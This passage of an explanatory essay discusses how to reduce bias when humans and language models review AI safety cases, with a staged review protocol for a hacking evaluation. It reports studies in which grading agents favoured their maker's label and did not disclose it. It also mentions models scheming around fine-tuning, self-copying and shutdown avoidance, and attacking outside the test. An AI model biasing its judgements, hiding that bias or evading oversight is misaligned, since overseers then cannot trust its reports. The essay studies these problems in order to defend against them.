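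*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) comes closer to a test, with an experiment on how labels influence language models that judge other texts. It measured the share of verdict changes that went in the direction the label suggested. With an ordinary prompt and accurate labels, the share was 1.00 for every model. When the procedure locked in the evidence first, the share ranged from about 0.00 to 0.77 across models. The measure doesn't show how many verdicts changed, so a share of 1.00 could come from a few changes or many.

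Revealing information in a fixed order is probably easier to use for safety cases than permanent blinding, because reviewers eventually see everything. They can judge the tests first, then learn the developer's name and consider its record. They can also write down their own doubts before hearing colleagues' opinions, as the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

### Imagining the opposite result

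Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a simpler remedy in 1984, using the two conflicting studies of the death penalty from the 1979 experiment. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective had little effect, but the question largely removed the students' preference for the study that supported their view.

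This is likely because people who believe they are already fair don't know what to change when told to be fair, and the question gives them something specific to do. However, it also reveals which comparison the researchers care about, so some students may have evened out their ratings without reading more carefully. The participants were also students judging short summaries, and an expert with a whole report may find it easier to justify rating the opposite result differently.

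Reviewers of AI models could check, with little extra work, whether a model's score influenced their criticisms. For example, if Martin is reviewing a model that completed six of 40 tasks, he could write beside each criticism whether he would have made it if the model had completed 26. If he thinks that 40 tasks are too few, the answer should be yes. But if he suspects that the model had a broken tool, he can reasonably answer no, because a broken tool could explain failures but not successes. The form should therefore include space for a reason, since a "no" isn't always a sign of bias.

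### Challengers and lists of doubts

Because some reviewers may still see only one side, an organisation can appoint someone else to argue the other. Barrett and colleagues recommend this for safety cases. The team writing the case first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Next, colleagues who didn't help write it look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and then outsiders do the same. The team revises the case after each round.

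Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which nobody expects the defence lawyer to be neutral. They argue that the developer's bias and the challengers' bias largely cancel out because they point in opposite directions. As evidence that challengers can help, they cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found the system might launch a missile by accident. This shows that an outsider can find a serious fault, but the outside review was not compared with an ordinary one.

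If one side has far more time, staff and information, the two sides' biases will cancel only by luck. Murrie's experiment suggests that merely being assigned to a side shifts people's judgement, so the person appointed to attack a case shouldn't also decide whether it passes, just as a trial has a separate judge.

A checklist can make reviewers look for the same defeaters whatever they think of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues propose one that includes checking whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout the case and whether the team has looked for evidence against its claim. In one of their examples, a team notices that it has picked an unusually hard test that even a dangerous model might fail, and replaces it with an easier one.

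This could reduce the difference caused by people stopping their search early because they like the result. But almost all the examples in this checklist encourage more doubt about safety. That suits developers, who wrote the case and want it to succeed. A worried outside reviewer also needs the reverse questions, such as whether a test was so easy that passing it is weak evidence about real attacks.

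### Opponents who agree on a test

In *adversarial collaboration*, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, people who disagree design a study together and write down what each possible result would show before they run it. This targets agreement effects, because someone who accepted the methods in advance can't easily call them fatally flawed after seeing the result. They can still argue that the result matters less than they had thought.

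For its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their disagreement. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The exercise did more to identify evidence that might matter to both sides than to bring them closer to agreement. One of the more useful questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

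Before testing begins for a safety case, a worried reviewer and an unworried one could agree on the tasks, the tools and what each score would mean. They do not need to agree on how likely the model is to be safe. This takes longer than working alone, and it may fail if one of them thinks no affordable test could settle the question.

### What more reviewers can't fix

Organisations often respond to doubtful reviews by asking for more of them. This helps if reviewers err in different directions, but not if they share a bias. Suppose that every reviewer rates a report one point too high because they all trust its famous author, and that individual ratings also scatter randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The typical error of the average of *n* ratings is

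√(1² + 2²/*n*)

which is 2.2 points for one reviewer, 1.4 for four and 1.02 for 100. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the shared point untouched. With 100 reviewers, the average would look very precise and still be a point too high.

An organisation gains more by recruiting reviewers with different biases, or by removing the cause of a shared bias, than by adding similar reviewers. This matters especially when the reviewers are language models, because anyone can produce a hundred reviews from the same model in minutes.

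### Language models as reviewers

Barrett and colleagues built such a panel to estimate how likely various defeaters are to hold. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave each a role such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and asked it to estimate the probability of an event. In each later round, every copy saw the earlier answers and estimated again, until the estimates had a standard deviation below ten percentage points or five rounds had passed. The final figure was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers had changed least.

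Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The panel was better *calibrated* than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then applied it to a safety case for hacking risks. The panel estimated a 66% probability that evaluators would bias their choice of tasks under pressure, and a 19% probability that a model would scheme its way around fine-tuning, a form of further training. When they repeated the process ten times, the estimates varied by only four to seven points.

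That consistency makes the panel reproducible, but it is little evidence of accuracy. All 50 "experts" are the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes whatever roles they play. Doing well on Metaculus questions is some evidence of skill, but questions about defeaters are different, and many will never have a known answer.

The agreement may also come partly from copying. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models on 20 texts and found that attaching an earlier evaluation shifted the scores of seven by 0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations. A panel whose members see one another's answers may therefore converge without learning anything. Keeping the first-round answers would at least show how much the models agreed before they saw one another's answers.

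#### Does the name change a model's rating?

Researchers can test for these effects more easily with models than with people, because a model can rate the same paper thousands of times with no memory of earlier readings. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, the experiment on economics papers described earlier, found that famous names and institutions raised ratings. Later experiments mostly found the same, though many of the effects were small.

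In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only the details about the author. All nine favoured highly ranked universities. For papers that the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the stronger university higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the version from the weaker university higher in 7.4%, with ties in the other 67.4%. The largest Llama model gave both versions the same rating in 97.2% of comparisons.

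The researchers also calculated finer ratings from the probability that a model gave each possible score, which made ties rare. One small model favoured the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. This measure counts even a difference of a hundredth of a point as a win, so the result shows that a preference is common but not that it is large.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. Naming a less prestigious university instead of Harvard or Stanford lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. It also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. These effects are far smaller than the effect of Vernon Smith's name on human referees, but the papers had already passed review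 at a leading journal, so few were borderline. The experiment also covered only ten papers and one model.

Models may also favour their own maker. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers shuffled labels attributing them to different models, so a fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, the agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose answers labelled as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. The agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 favoured its own company's label on general questions but not on the proofs. In the 250 runs checked for each agent on each set of questions, neither agent told the user that labels had influenced its choices.

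*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them by having 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story was about their own company, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such tendency. On a scale where 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. The experiment compared models' responses to real stories rather than changing the company name in a fixed text, so it is less direct evidence of a source effect than the shuffled-label results.

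Not every experiment has found favouritism. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) asked models to score plans for defending computer networks and swapped the names of the models that had written them. Seeing its own name on a plan changed a model's score by an average of 0.0. Of these experiments, this one is closest in subject to the hacking report, so a source effect in AI safety reviews is plausible but far from certain.

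*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports 192,000 ratings of 4,800 statements by four models. All four agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China", and the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points, was in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. In one case, it rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. Like Javdani and Chang's experiment with economists, the study measured agreement with claims, not judgements of evidence.

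#### Does the conclusion change it?

The evidence about conclusions is less direct. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task when models had to revise a belief after contrary evidence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that judge whether responses are safe. The models rarely changed their judgement when the given context or definition of safety conflicted with their prior view. A model told to define severe harm as losses above $1 billion might therefore still apply its own definition.

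Language models' biases may not resemble human ones. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in four experiments on political motivated reasoning and didn't find the human pattern. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from some comparisons. The mismatch with human results is a reason not to use models in place of human reviewers in bias experiments, but it doesn't show that models judge evidence fairly.

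*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models might also have picked up the preference for positive results from the papers they were trained on. It proposes testing whether models review better after reading about failed studies, but doesn't report having run the test.

An organisation can test its own model for this bias before relying on it. It can give one copy of the model the hacking report with six completed tasks, give a fresh copy the same report with 26, and compare their ratings of the methods. A human reviewer can't be tested this way because they would remember the first version.

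#### Removing the label works better than asking for fairness

Betley and colleagues also tried two instructions. Telling the agents to load only the columns of the file "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment" removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An instruction to do something specific worked more reliably than an appeal to fairness, as it had with the students in 1984.

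Removing a name doesn't always hide the source, because a model may recognise the text. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data had included earlier versions or news coverage. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could. A new evaluation report is less likely to be in the training data, but a reviewing model may still recognise its own maker's style or product details.

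Using models from several companies would help reduce bias toward any one company, but it wouldn't remove biases the models share. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred papers written by language models, whichever model did the reviewing. A developer that drafts its safety case with a model might gain the same advantage.

Models can also differ systematically in how strictly they judge. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), two models from different companies judged 3,534 medical answers. The first rated 1,147 answers unsafe that the second rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Random disagreement would have split those cases about evenly. Either model would mostly apply the same standard if asked again, so someone has to check a sample of the answers to find out which standard is right.

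### A protocol for the hacking report

Several of these procedures can be combined. Suppose four reviewers assess the 40 hacking tasks, and a coordinator who doesn't rate anything controls what they see. The days are invented:

| Stage | What reviewers see | What they record | Days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Tasks, tools, time limits, scoring rules and threshold | Rating of the methods, and what each possible score would show | 3 |
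| 2. Results | Scores and a sample of test logs from "Model A" | How strongly the results support one fixed claim | 2 |
| 3. Context | The developer's name, its verdict and the rest of the safety case | Probability that the model is safe enough | 2 |

At each stage, reviewers record their answers alone before discussing them. They can change an earlier answer, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change. They must also say whether they would have made the change if the result had gone the other way.

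In stage 1, reviewers decide whether to compare the company's 25% limit with the model's measured success rate or with the top of its 95% interval. If they require the whole interval to be below 25%, the model passes only if it completes four tasks or fewer, so a result of six fails. The developer may object that the rule is strict, but it can't claim that anyone chose the rule to fail its model.

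The procedure takes more of the reviewers' time. If an ordinary review takes each person five days, four reviewers need 20 working days. The protocol needs 28, plus perhaps four for the coordinator, for a total of 32, or 60% more. Much of stage 1 can take place while the developer is still training the model, so the extra work need not delay the release by the same proportion. But if the developer then adds a new tool or changes the safeguards, the reviewers may have to reassess part of the plan.

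Reviewers also lose useful context in the early stages. They can't tell from a plan whether the tasks are so hard that every model will score zero. The testers could reduce this risk by trying the tasks on an older model first and including its scores in the plan. Reviewers also can't easily tell whether the testers got the best performance out of "Model A", because the right tools and instructions depend on which model it is. A specialist who knows the model's identity but not its scores could check this separately.

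The coordinator should disclose some information before its planned stage. If the logs show the model attacking a computer outside the test, the coordinator has to report it immediately, even though that reveals something about the result. Reviewers must also be free to abandon a plan that turns out to be bad, since a threshold everyone approved in advance can still be wrong.

The protocol can't keep reviewers' priors out of the last stage, when they decide whether the model is safe enough. But if Martin rated the methods eight out of ten before seeing the results and later wants to lower that to five, the board will see both ratings and can ask him what he learned about the methods in between.
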